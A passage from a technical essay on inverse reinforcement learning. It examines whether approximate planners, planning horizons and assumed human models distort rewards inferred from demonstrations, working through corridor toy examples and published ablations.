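A larger reward network made things worse, so the candidate rewards were probably not too simple to include the true one. Resets helped most, and they are the repair closest to solving the inner loop, since each one forces the learner to train a policy on the current reward from scratch. Because the demonstrations, the environment and the body all stayed the same, this is about as direct as evidence for the computational view gets.

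This still falls short of proof. Sapora and colleagues reset the policy because a new one visits states that a trained one avoids, so the discriminator learns about those states too. Solving the inner loop exactly and sampling only finished policies would not provide that coverage. They never ran such a version because they expected it to need too much interaction. GAIL is also a weak baseline. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a discriminator's output depends so heavily on the policy it was trained against that it is typically useless for training a new one. The shaping result also suggests that the retraining procedure caused some of the slowness, which could happen with a good reward too.

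### Whether alternation has to fail

Zeng and colleagues show that alternating between policy and reward updates converges if the policy learns on a faster timescale than the reward, because the policy can then stay close enough to the best one for the current reward. They also bound the number of steps this takes. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the method converges to the best-fitting reward overall. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends this guarantee to neural-network rewards, provided the networks are wide enough.

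So the lag causes the damage, and alternating is only one way of producing it. But the convergence result of Zeng and colleagues assumes that each policy step is computed exactly, as Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*. Their own guarantee of steady improvement makes a similar assumption. In a large environment, a few noisy updates to a neural network replace that exact step.

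Putting more work into the inner loop has had mixed results. In *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026) calculate how the trained policy would respond to a change in the reward. Their formula holds when the inner problem is solved exactly, but in practice they only approximate that solution. On two small control tasks, with equal computing budgets, they report policies competitive with those from alternating reward and policy updates, though one would expect the policy to keep up with the reward on small tasks anyway.

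Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the loop. They train a generative model to imitate the demonstrator, use it to work out which small changes to an action would make that action more or less likely, and from these reconstruct first the values and then the reward. Across six tasks, the average correlation with the true reward was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the method of Zeng and colleagues and 0.66 for AIRL, another alternating method. The computational view would predict this improvement, but the gap is modest, and the new method differs from the others in much more than the missing loop. The new method also has a computational weakness. When the researchers used a different type of generative model and trained it for the same number of passes, the recovered rewards got worse, possibly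 because the imitation was less accurate.

Correlations can also mislead because, as *IR$^3$* (2026) notes, a reconstructed reward can match the true one on average and still differ in the regions that most affect a policy's training.

The discriminator can also lag behind the policy. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a language model, one discriminator update per policy step leaves the discriminator undertrained, and the policy can exploit its noisy rewards. The remedies are similar to those in EvIL: storing past outputs and updating the discriminator several times per policy step, plus capping extreme rewards.

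*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) provides a counterpart to the short chains. It uses human feedback rather than demonstrations to correct a flawed reward. In a glucose-monitoring task, the corrected reward produced a good policy when training lasted as long as it had during the correction, but performance deteriorated with substantially more training. The resulting advice is to retrain for the same number of steps, which in effect treats the training budget as part of the reward.

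### A faithful fit to a false model

The usual reply is that better computation only brings the learner closer to the best fit under its assumed model of the human, and that model may be false. The convergence theorems don't answer this objection because they guarantee only that the learner converges to that best fit.

Suppose the true reward in the corridor is unchanged, but the demonstrator again has its earlier bias towards nearby rewards, so it takes the snack in 90 per cent of runs and reaches the meal in only 10 per cent. The learner still assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 9.6. With an exact planner, it predicts the meal 90 per cent of the time under the true reward, so the gradient is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the meal's inferred worth falls from 1 to 0.37. With the earlier faulty planner, which reaches the meal in only 10 per cent of runs, the learner's prediction under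 the true reward matches the demonstrator's behaviour, so the gradient is zero and the inferred reward stays correct.

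## The view that an approximate planner is itself a model of the human

In the corridor, a faulty planner recovered the correct reward from a biased demonstrator because both undervalued the distant meal. We can say that two errors cancelled, or that the faulty planner modeled this demonstrator better than exact planning did.

An inference algorithm compares the demonstrations only with its planner's predictions. If the planner always produces the same policy for a given reward, the algorithm behaves exactly as if it assumed that the demonstrator chooses the way the planner does. A three-step planner can therefore be described as a poor approximation of an optimal person or as an exact model of a person who looks three steps ahead, and the code and the recovered reward are the same either way.

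How the error divides depends on whether the network counts as the human model. The earlier table of errors counted the learner's wrong discount as misspecification (+0.217) and the leaky network as approximation error (−0.198). But discounting by 0.9 and then losing a tenth at each step amounts to discounting by 0.81, which is close to the demonstrator's 0.8. If the network counts as the human model, the misspecification is 0.019 and the approximation error is zero.

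The half-trained policy in Guided Cost Learning cannot be treated as a model of the human, because it is not a fixed function of the reward and so does not define how a person with a given reward would behave.

### Shortcuts that assume something about the demonstrator

Some researchers defend a computational shortcut as a claim about people. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, wanted to avoid computing Z, the sum over all paths in the entropy model. Their tasks have continuous actions, so Z is an integral over every possible sequence of actions. They replace the total reward around the demonstrated sequence u with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at u. The integral then has a known formula, which gives

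log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

Here g is the slope of the total reward at u, H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and d is the number of action variables. Near a peak, the first term penalises reward functions that leave the demonstration on a slope, and the second favours those that put it on a sharp peak. The formula does not use reward values far from the demonstration.

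Suppose the demonstrator chooses a single number, and the reward has two peaks with the same shape near the top, one of height 1 and one of height 3. Under the exact entropy model, the demonstrator is about seven times (e²) as likely to choose the higher peak. If it always chooses the lower one, a learner using the exact model has to infer that the higher peak is not really higher, but the local formula does not lead to that conclusion.

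Levine and Koltun say their approximation amounts to assuming that the expert optimises locally instead of planning globally. Their example is a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route.

They tested the method on a simulated plane with a reward peak in the middle and four pits around it. Some demonstrations were globally optimal paths, and others were locally optimal, made by starting with random actions and improving them until no small change helped. To score a recovered reward, they computed the globally best paths under it from 32 new starting points and measured how much true reward those paths lost. The method converged to the correct policy with either kind of demonstration. A maximum entropy method that assumes global optimality failed to converge when the demonstrations were only locally optimal, however many it received.

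This supports treating the shortcut as a human model, because the recovered reward also worked with a planner that did not use the shortcut. The comparison with maximum entropy is less clear because that method had to divide states and actions into a grid, which added its own errors. The two methods therefore differed in computation as well as in their assumptions about the demonstrator. If the demonstrations are globally optimal, the local assumption also makes the method ignore the information they contain about the paths not taken.

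In *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, MacGlashan and Littman (2015) limit how far ahead the planner looks. Their receding-horizon planner finds the best plan for the next h steps, takes the first step and plans again. Their algorithm searches for the reward that makes this planner, with Boltzmann noise, most likely to produce the demonstrations. With h = 0 the reward is just a list of preferred actions, and with a long enough horizon the method becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

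In one experiment, the demonstrator crossed a 900-cell grid optimally, avoiding obstacles on the way to a goal. After four demonstrations, learners with horizons of 1 and 6 reached the goal in all three new situations, hitting between one and three obstacles each time. A learner with a horizon of 45 hit none, but its training took 8.0 seconds, compared with 1.7 for the six-step learner. (The horizon was not the only difference, because the short-horizon learners also had features for the distance to each kind of cell.)

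The reward learned with the six-step horizon looked more like the demonstrator's value function, which rises smoothly towards the goal, than like its true reward, which changes abruptly from cell to cell. MacGlashan and Littman explain that the learned reward compensates for the agent's short lookahead by guiding it. The demonstrator planned all the way to the goal, so the six-step planner is a false model of it, and that modelling error distorted the recovered reward.

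### Models that limit the demonstrator on purpose

Other researchers design the planner to reproduce the demonstrator's limits. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models the demonstrator as a short program that chooses noisily among actions according to their expected value. The demonstrator may have false beliefs, and it may discount a reward d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), which makes it prefer a large later reward from a distance but switch to a smaller, earlier one when the smaller one is close. A naive demonstrator does not foresee this switch, while a sophisticated one does and may take a longer route to avoid temptation. The learner computes a joint probability distribution over the demonstrator's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise.

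In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A learner that allows for time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because temptation could explain the doughnuts. A learner that leaves it out infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat one of the visits as noise. Evans and colleagues calculated this by enumerating a grid of possible agents, so the limits are part of the model of the person, not side effects of approximate computation.

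*Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a companion paper summarised by Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, added greedy agents, myopic agents and agents that plan by random simulation. Even in simple everyday scenarios, a learner that assumed these agents were optimal could make arbitrarily bad mistakes about them. Inference algorithms also commonly use random simulation to save time, so one paper can use the procedure as a shortcut and another can use it as a model of the demonstrator.

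Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, limit the number of states the modelled agent may explore before it has to act. The agent draws this limit at random, then runs a noisy version of A*, a search algorithm that favours states with a low sum of cost so far and estimated distance to the goal. When it reaches the limit, the agent follows the partial plan it has found. It searches again when it reaches the end of that plan or when something unexpected happens.

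The learner keeps several guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the demonstrator moves, the learner gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move, and runs another short search only when a plan runs out or no longer fits. Limiting the search budget models a person who cannot plan everything in advance, and it also means the learner does not have to solve the whole environment for every possible goal.

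In one test, the learner had to work out which of three gems an agent wanted in a maze where keys open the doors to the gems. Three quarters of the way through a run, it ranked the right gem first 74 per cent of the time, using 0.86 seconds of computation per step. A Bayesian learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality and planned by value iteration ranked the right gem first 33 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and used 154 seconds per step.

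Most of that gap came from computation rather than the human model, because value iteration had not converged on the maze's roughly 100,000 states. The researchers also ran a version that concentrated on states in the demonstrations, which it had to see in advance. This version scored 80 per cent at the same point, but a quarter of the way through the run it scored 44 per cent and the bounded model scored 74. Some of the demonstrations came from the bounded model, which gave that model an advantage.

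Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the learner on demonstrators that did not match the model. With five human players, it inferred the right goal 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in a block-stacking task with five possible goals. With simulated agents that estimated distance more crudely than the learner assumed, its accuracy in the block task fell from 87 to 43 per cent, partly because those agents behaved erratically.

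Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer the budget along with the reward. They use anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. The learner averages the probability of each action over the possible budgets b:

P(a | s) = Σ p(b) P(a | s, R, b), summed over b

This takes no more computation than running the planner once with the largest budget, because that run passes through all the smaller budgets.

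Their first test used simulated agents in a maze with five exits, and the learner had to infer the reward at each exit. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The learner predicted their next action correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model with a fitted noise level. It inferred how far ahead the agents searched almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that its remaining mistakes came entirely from errors in the inferred exit rewards. But the agents also chose partly at random, so even a perfect model would have made some mistakes. A learner can evidently identify how far someone plans and still infer their rewards incorrectly.

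The method also works on human chess games, where the budget is the number of positions a tree search explores. The inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. These games do not test reward inference, because the researchers assumed that every player wanted to win.

### Using the same planner for inference and action

If the learner has to act with a limited planner, there is a case for using the same planner for inference, even if it does not resemble any human.

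Wainwright (2006), in *Estimating the "Wrong" Graphical Model*, studies a similar problem in Markov random fields, which are probability models of many linked variables, such as the pixels of an image. When computation is limited, both fitting the model to data and using it to predict, for example to remove noise from a new image, need approximations. Wainwright proves that using the same approximation for both can be better than fitting the model correctly, although the fitted parameters stay wrong even with unlimited data. The errors in fitting partly compensate for the errors in prediction. In the conference version, *Estimating the Wrong Markov Random Field* (2005), one matched method substantially outperformed a commonly used heuristic.

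The corridor planner that lost a fixed share of the meal's value has the same property. If the learner also acts with that planner, its inflated estimate of the meal's value makes it reach the meal as often as the demonstrator did. With the correct value, it would rarely get there.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis make a related argument, without demonstrations, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). They distinguish the designer's reward, which measures success, from the reward the agent plans with. An agent that plans perfectly can do no better than use the designer's reward, but a limited agent may do better with a different one. The best choice is never worse than the designer's reward, because that reward is among the options.

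For example, making the snack slightly unpleasant for the three-step planner in the corridor raises the true reward it earns from 0.5 to 0.729.

Both arguments show that a particular planner can perform well with a wrong reward, which is enough if the aim is imitation. But if the aim is to learn what the demonstrator wants, matching the planners makes the error harder to notice, because the agent behaves well in the check most people would run.

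### Objections

A reward that works with one planner may be useless with another. In the corridor, a planner that looks only one step ahead acts optimally if the reward for each action is that action's optimal value, Q(s, a). With this planner, that reward would explain an optimal demonstrator perfectly. An exact planner given the same reward would never eat the meal, because eating earns 1 and ends the episode. Stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 earns 0.9 and stepping back earns 0.81, so pacing between them forever is worth about 8.6 from cell 2. Anyone who upgrades the planner but keeps the old reward could run into this problem.

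Machine shortcuts also need not resemble human ones. The grid in Levine and Koltun's maximum entropy baseline would describe a person who can only move between fixed points. The importance sampler that usually missed the distant meal doesn't describe any person, since its mistakes change from one batch to the next. A half-trained policy may also be a poor model of someone who is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, which studies such demonstrators, assumes either that their average regret vanishes over time or that they converge to an optimal Boltzmann policy. A policy trained on a changing reward need not do either.

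Even a limit that is real in one task may not carry over to another. Shah and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that people plan in the same way for variations of one task, but expect biases to differ between tasks because people use different rules of thumb for each. A search budget inferred from someone's chess games may not help predict how they shop.

Predicting a person's choices well also doesn't establish how they plan. In chess, Jacob and colleagues compared their model, which inferred search budgets, with one that fixed the amount of search and varied how much each player relied on it instead of on typical human moves. In both models, stronger players relied more on search. With players grouped by rating, the budget model predicted 44.2 per cent of moves and the fixed-search model 43.8 per cent, so the data barely favour one account of the players' limits over the other.

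Behaviour in the corridor cannot always distinguish an impatient person from one who plans badly, however much of it we observe. A person who discounts by 0.81 per step behaves exactly like one who discounts by 0.9 but loses a tenth of the value at each step while planning. If the snack is worth 0.6, both take it, because each calculates that the meal is worth 0.531 from cell 0. This is the right choice for the first person, but the second has made a mistake, because the meal is worth 0.729 by their own discount. The second person would probably be glad of a reminder, so a robot designed to help has to distinguish between the two.

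### Telling a useful model from a lucky error

Two planners can match a demonstrator equally well in one environment while one matches better than the other in a different environment. The earlier demonstrator discounts by 0.8 per step and chooses with β = 10. One planner is the network with an effective discount of 0.81. The other discounts by 0.9 per step and takes a further 30 per cent off the meal's value, whatever the distance. From cell 0 of the original corridor, the meal's value is 0.512 for the demonstrator, 0.531 for the network and 0.510 for the other planner, which is therefore the closer match.

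If the corridor is four cells longer and everyone knows the snack is worth 0.25, the demonstrator sets off for the meal 40 per cent of the time. The network predicts 45 per cent and the other planner 70 per cent, so the other planner's closer match in the original corridor was due to a lucky error.

A more direct test varies how hard it is to plan while keeping the rewards fixed. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star in one maze, but to the blue star in another where the orange one is harder to find. The best route to the orange star is the same length in both mazes, so Boltzmann noise cannot explain the switch.

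Researchers could test the same idea on people by giving them more time or a map. If the bounded model is right, the inferred budget should rise and the inferred reward should stay the same. If the inferred reward changes instead, it was probably compensating for a wrong model of how people plan. This test would also distinguish an impatient person from one who loses value while planning, because a map should change only the second person's choices. The chess results are partial evidence, because inferred budgets rose with thinking time, but the researchers did not infer what the players wanted.

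Agreement with human observers is weaker evidence, because people could share a mistaken theory of how others plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess an agent's goal at intervals during ten runs. The people's average guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' learner and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann learner. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain behaviour like that of their naive and sophisticated agents, and the highest-rated explanations involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. These results show that the models' inferences from behaviour are much like people's.

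If a recovered reward is the demonstrator's, it should remain useful when the planner changes. Levine and Koltun's rewards passed this test on the simulated plane, where a global planner used rewards inferred under the local assumption. They could not run the test on people driving in a simulator, because nobody knew the drivers' true rewards. An aggressive driver averaged 158.2 kilometres an hour and the paths planned with the recovered reward averaged 158.1, but a tailgater averaged 115.3 and the planned paths only 97.5. With real people, one could instead use an exact planner to find the best route under the recovered reward, show it to them and ask whether they would rather have taken it.

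## Does a stronger planner give a better reward?

If a recovered reward is wrong because the planner was weak, inferring the reward again with a stronger planner should correct it. A planner-strength ablation tests this by keeping the demonstrations, human model, candidate rewards and optimiser the same and changing only the planner. The researcher might search deeper, draw more samples or replace a neural network with an exact solver.

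The same exact planner should score every recovered reward. If the planner that helped infer a reward also scores it, a good score may only mean that the planner acts well, or that its errors in inference and in action cancel. Stronger planners are slower, so the comparison should fix the number of reward updates and let computing time vary. If computing time were fixed instead, the stronger planner would get fewer updates, and optimisation error would rise as approximation error fell.

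Exact scoring is only possible in a small environment, but the dispute is about large ones. Researchers usually weaken the planner in a small environment and hope that it fails in the same way it would in a large one.

### What each cause predicts

This example uses the corridor demonstrator who discounts by 0.8 per step and sets off for the meal 53 per cent of the time. As before, the learner has to infer only what the snack is worth (the true figure is 0.5), but it now has unlimited data. Its planner loses a share of the value at each step, and a stronger planner loses a smaller share.

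| Value lost per step | Snack's worth, right discount (0.8) | Error | Snack's worth, wrong discount (0.9) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.361 | 0.139 |
| 10% | 0.361 | 0.139 | 0.519 | 0.019 |
| 5% | 0.427 | 0.073 | 0.613 | 0.113 |
| none | 0.500 | 0 | 0.717 | 0.217 |

As the planner gets stronger, the error shrinks steadily to zero if the discount is right, as expected when approximation is the only problem. If the discount is wrong, the error shrinks and then grows, because the effects of the leak and the wrong discount nearly cancel when the leak is about 10 per cent. Someone who tested only the two leakiest planners would conclude that the planner was the problem, while someone who compared only the 10 per cent leak with exact planning would conclude that better planning does harm. An ablation therefore needs several planner strengths, including an exact one if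 possible.

Any error that remains with an exact planner has a cause other than planning. More demonstrations reduce statistical error and more updates reduce optimisation error, but neither removes ambiguity or misspecification.

If a stronger planner makes the results worse, the reason is harder to identify. The weak planner's errors may have been cancelling a fault in the human model, as in the table. Alternatively, the optimiser may have got stuck, since a stronger planner can make the fit harder to improve by small steps. Restarting the optimiser from the reward found with the weak planner, while still using the strong planner, can test for this second problem. If the optimiser reaches a better fit than before, it had been stuck.

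Theory supports the prediction for approximation error. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* analyses a method that starts with a few inner steps and adds one more with each reward update. The method still converges to the best-fitting reward, so a planner can be poor at first if it improves quickly enough.

### Exact planning against a learned planner

Shah and colleagues compared an approximate planner with an exact one while studying whether a learner can work out a demonstrator's biases from data. They generated random gridworlds of 14 by 14 cells, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty, with walls in at most half the grid. The demonstrators were simulated:

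- an optimal agent;
- a naive and a sophisticated agent, which overvalue immediate rewards in the two ways that Evans and colleagues modelled;
- a myopic agent, which plans only a short way ahead;
- an overconfident and an underconfident agent, which misjudge how often a move will go astray.

Each also had a noisy version that chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities, which made twelve demonstrators in all.

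The approximate planner was the value iteration network, which ran ten rounds of value iteration. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said ten rounds were probably too few for the network to represent exact value iteration, whatever its weights.

The network learns to plan by imitating examples, so the human model depends on whose behaviour it imitates. Shah and colleagues trained one version on simulated optimal agents and another on simulated Boltzmann agents. Their Algorithm 1 instead trained the network on 7,000 of the real demonstrator's policies, in grids where it knew the rewards, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other grids. Algorithm 2 knew no rewards. It started from the network trained on optimal agents and adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies. (Without that starting point it recovered almost nothing, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem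 would lead one to expect.)

The researchers scored each recovered reward by having an exact planner act on it and recording how much true reward the planner earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They averaged the results over ten runs.

For the exact comparison, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with soft value iteration, which gradients can pass through. With the optimal demonstrator, this scored 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 for Algorithm 1 and 86.2 for Algorithm 2. They concluded that the loss from using an approximate planner is much larger than the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases.

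The 86.2 seems to belong to a variant that alternates between updating the planner and updating the rewards. The joint version, which the paper defines as Algorithm 2, scored 88.5 in the full results. This correction is small compared with the gap from 98.1. The choice of demonstrator is a bigger problem, because an optimal demonstrator has no biases and so learning them cannot help. The network that assumed optimal choice had already scored 87.3.

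### Twelve demonstrators instead of one

The full results include all twelve demonstrators. Averaging them in two groups of six gives a different picture.

| Planner and human model | Noise-free demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Network, learned from known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 86.6 | 92.5 |
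| Network, learned jointly with the rewards (Algorithm 2) | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact soft value iteration | 95.8 | 48.1 |

For the noise-free demonstrators, exact planning scores about 9 points higher than the network that assumes optimal choice, and learning the human model with Algorithm 1 adds nothing. For the noisy demonstrators, exact planning adds less than 1 point and Algorithm 1 adds about 45. Across all twelve demonstrators, exact planning raises the average from 67.0 to 71.9, while Algorithm 1 raises it to 89.5. The published conclusion fits the noise-free demonstrators but is badly wrong for the noisy ones.

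But learning the biases accounts for only part of the 45-point gain. The network that assumed Boltzmann rationality gained 37 of those points by allowing for noise, without learning anything about the particular demonstrator. Nearly all of the remaining 8 come from the two noisy demonstrators that overvalue immediate rewards. Algorithm 1 scored about 99 per cent on both, compared with 77 and 75 under the Boltzmann assumption. On the noisy overconfident demonstrator, it scored 79 per cent, compared with 84 under the Boltzmann assumption.

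The exact planner did well with noise-free demonstrators even though it ignored their biases. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the cell with the highest reward. A biased demonstrator that ends up in that cell reveals it, whatever route it takes. The myopic demonstrator may never notice the best cell, and exact planning scored 87.5 per cent with it, compared with at least 96 per cent with every other noise-free one. The same biases might have lowered the score much more in grids where the smaller rewards mattered more.

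For two demonstrators, exact planning gave a worse reward than the network that assumed optimality. The score fell from 52.8 to 47.7 for the noisy naive agent and from 51.5 to 48.0 for the noisy sophisticated one. Exact planning would cause such a drop if it removed an error that had been offsetting another. But the network's averages are uncertain by about 2 points, so I would not draw strong conclusions from these drops.

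Choosing the method that best predicted actions would have meant choosing one that learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. Shah and colleagues also tested each planner and reward on grids with the same rewards but with the walls in different places. Joint training without the optimal starting point predicted the most actions, 69 per cent on average, yet its rewards scored only 2.6 per cent. Exact planning predicted the fewest, 24 per cent, but its rewards scored 71.9 per cent.

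### The noise the exact planner assumed

Replacing the network with soft value iteration may have changed the model of the human as well as the planner. Soft value iteration needs a noise level, which Shah and colleagues do not state. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers typically set the noise level to a constant, whatever the type or quality of the human feedback.

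The results conflict on how much noise the exact planner assumed. On noisy demonstrators, its scores closely follow those of the network that assumed optimal choice. For the unbiased demonstrator with Boltzmann noise, the two scored 8.7 and 8.5 per cent, while the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality scored 90.7. This suggests that the exact planner assumed very little noise. But it predicted only 26 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, when guessing among the five available actions would get 20 per cent. A planner that assumed near-optimal choices and had a nearly perfect reward should have done far better.

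The wrong noise level may not be the whole explanation. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong noise level in the entropy model does not change the ranking of policies, and this learner could rescale its rewards to compensate. Another possible cause is that the noisy demonstrators followed the Boltzmann rule, whereas soft value iteration belongs to the entropy model. Gradient descent may also have stopped far from the best fit.

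Running the exact planner at several noise levels, and with the demonstrators' own kind of noise, would narrow this down. Shah expected such a planner to do well. He told Filan that anyone willing to assume Boltzmann rationality would do better without the network.

### Varying the planner and the human model together

Errors can come from either the planner or the human model, so an experiment should vary both. The simplest design has four cells: an approximate and an exact planner, each with the original human model and with a better one. The corridor, with the planner that loses 10 per cent per step, is a complete example.

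| Error in the snack's worth | Leaky planner | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 0.019 | 0.217 |
| Right discount | 0.139 | 0 |

Exact planning increases the error by 0.198 when the discount is wrong and reduces it by 0.139 when the discount is right. This is a statistical interaction, because the effect of one change depends on the other. Averaged over the two cases, exact planning increases the error by 0.029, which describes neither case. Making the planner exact or correcting the discount increases the error when done alone, but doing both eliminates it, so an engineer who tested each repair separately would reject both.

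Shah and colleagues filled three of the four cells. They left out exact planning with a learned human model because the trainable weights that let their network learn how someone plans also make its planning inexact.

If the two improvements added up, the missing cell would score 95.8 per cent for the noise-free demonstrators and 93.2 for the noisy ones, but the real figures could be higher or lower. No score can exceed 100, so for the noisy demonstrators exact planning could add at most 7.5 points to what Algorithm 1 achieved. The paper bases its conclusion on the optimal demonstrator alone. The missing cell is nearly known in that case, because the assumption of optimality is already correct and learning could hardly improve on 98.1.

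One way to fill the cell is to give exact value iteration a few adjustable settings, such as the shape of the discounting, the planning depth, the confidence that moves will succeed, and the noise level. The learner would fit these settings in the grids with known rewards, then keep them fixed while it inferred the other rewards. The test would favor this method, since Shah and colleagues created their biased demonstrators by modifying value iteration in similar ways, whereas a real person's habits might not match any setting. Still, the method would be an example of the middle ground Shah and colleagues recommend between learning everything from data and building in known human biases.

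### Planner changes in recent systems

Recent robot and driving systems have also changed the planner, but each comparison changed something else too.

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving system that generates candidate paths and follows the one with the highest learned score. The scores are learned from 1,360 hours of human driving using the entropy model's path formula, with the sum Z taken only over the candidates. The earlier system generated its candidates by a fixed recipe, and most didn't suit the situation. The new system generates them by tree search, which in effect gives the learner a better sampler. It had the best overall performance in simulation and in more than 500 miles of driving around Las Vegas.

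The learned scores may have improved, but tree search also supplies the candidates when the car is driving, so the car would probably drive better even with the old scores. Training also changed, with more weight on speed and on the first moments of each path. Nobody knows the human drivers' true reward, but using each set of learned scores to choose among the other system's candidates would still help show whether the scores improved.

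Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, came closer to separating the two roles of the planner. They trained a small car to follow a track from one recorded drive. With a policy trained by GAIL, the car strayed from the demonstrated path by 0.56 metres on average. A planner acting on the same learned reward reduced this to 0.37 metres. When the planner also produced the learner's behaviour during reward learning, the average fell to 0.17 metres.

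The first improvement came from acting better on an unchanged reward. Only the second improvement bears on inference, because a planner drove the car in both systems. But the two systems used different formulas to calculate the reward from the discriminator's output, and the system that scored 0.37 needed hand tuning before it could drive.

A successor, MPAIL2, learns from camera images on real robot arms. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) reports that MPAIL2 picked up and placed a block in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 16 per cent for a version without the planner, each at its best point in training. Removing the planner changes both how the robot acts in the test and which experiences the reward learner sees, so this gap does not measure the quality of the reward.

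Han and colleagues took saved copies of MPAIL2 from a simulated block-pushing task and ran each copy with its planner switched on and off. After 100 rounds of training, the robot succeeded 48 per cent of the time with the planner and 22 per cent with the policy alone. After 500 rounds, it succeeded 34 per cent of the time with the planner and 63 per cent without it. Both runs of each copy used the same reward, and that reward's agreement with the true reward did not drop late in training. They attribute the reversal to the planner's search, whose averaged output drifted away from the best plan it had sampled.

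Extra search made the robot better at one stage and worse at another, so a planner's strength has to be measured on the rewards it will optimize. The result also shows why an independent scorer is useful. With the planner on, success fell from 70 per cent at round 200 to 34 per cent at round 500, and anyone judging the reward by that drop would have concluded that it was getting worse.

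## Does planning over a shorter horizon spoil the reward?

The simplest way to reduce computation in the inner loop is to plan less far ahead. A step limit or a discount factor can set the effective horizon, which is how far ahead the learner plans during inference. One theorem suggests that even a slightly wrong horizon can ruin the recovered reward. But in experiments with little data, a horizon shorter than the demonstrator's often gave better results than the correct one.

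### A horizon that is too short

Suppose the demonstrator discounts by 0.9 and walks to the meal in the original corridor, while the learner plans only two steps ahead and is given the snack's value of 0.5. From cell 0, the meal is more than two steps away, so the learner can reproduce the walk only by assigning reward to the corridor cells themselves. If the meal is worth 1, a reward of 0.3 for entering each of cells 1, 2 and 3 is enough. Two steps to the right then earn 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57, which is more than the snack is worth. At cell 2, the meal is within the planning horizon, and the planner continues to it.

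Given this reward, a planner with a full horizon instead paces back and forth in the corridor forever. Each step there earns 0.3, so pacing is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.0, while the route to the meal is worth only 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + 0.729 = 1.54. The planner never eats, so its true score is zero.

The short horizon made this outcome possible but not inevitable. Potential shaping can produce a reward that leads both planners to the meal. If we repeat the earlier shaping of the corridor with a potential of zero in cell 0, the first step right earns 0.729, the rest of the walk earns nothing, and every step back earns a negative reward, so both planners walk to the meal. But the reward for entering cell 1 is now 0.729 from the left and -0.171 from the right, so a learner that stores one number per cell cannot represent it. Another fix is to keep the true reward and give the two-step planner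 an estimate of the value of the cell where each plan ends.

A low discount factor does less damage here than a step limit. From cell 0, a learner that assumes a factor of 0.7 discounts the meal to 0.7³ = 0.343 of its value, so it has to infer that the meal is worth more than 1.46 to explain the walk. This overstates the meal's value but keeps the reward in the right place.

### A horizon that is too long

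In the reverse case, the demonstrator has a discount of 0.7 and the learner assumes 0.9. From cell 0, the demonstrator values the meal at 0.343 and takes the snack. The learner calculates that the meal would be worth 0.729 of its full value from there, so it concludes from the demonstrator's choice that the full value is less than 0.5 / 0.729 = 0.69. The true value is 1. If the learner estimates the meal's value at 0.5, it will also expect the demonstrator to take the snack when the meal is only two steps away, but the demonstrator would walk to the meal because it is then worth 0.7.

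Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, give a similar example with five states. The agent receives a reward of 1 in a nearby state, 10 in a more distant one and −8 in a penalty state. With a discount factor of 0.35, it heads for the nearby state. A maximum entropy learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.9 recovered rewards of −0.1 for the nearby state, 9.9 for the distant one and 0.5 for the penalty state. Planning with these rewards, the learner chose a different first action from the agent's.

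So the recovered reward did not even reproduce the behaviour it came from. A large enough reward in the nearby state would have reproduced it despite the discount of 0.9, so the wrong discount cannot be the only cause, and the fitting method must also have fallen short.

### Why a small error in the discount can matter

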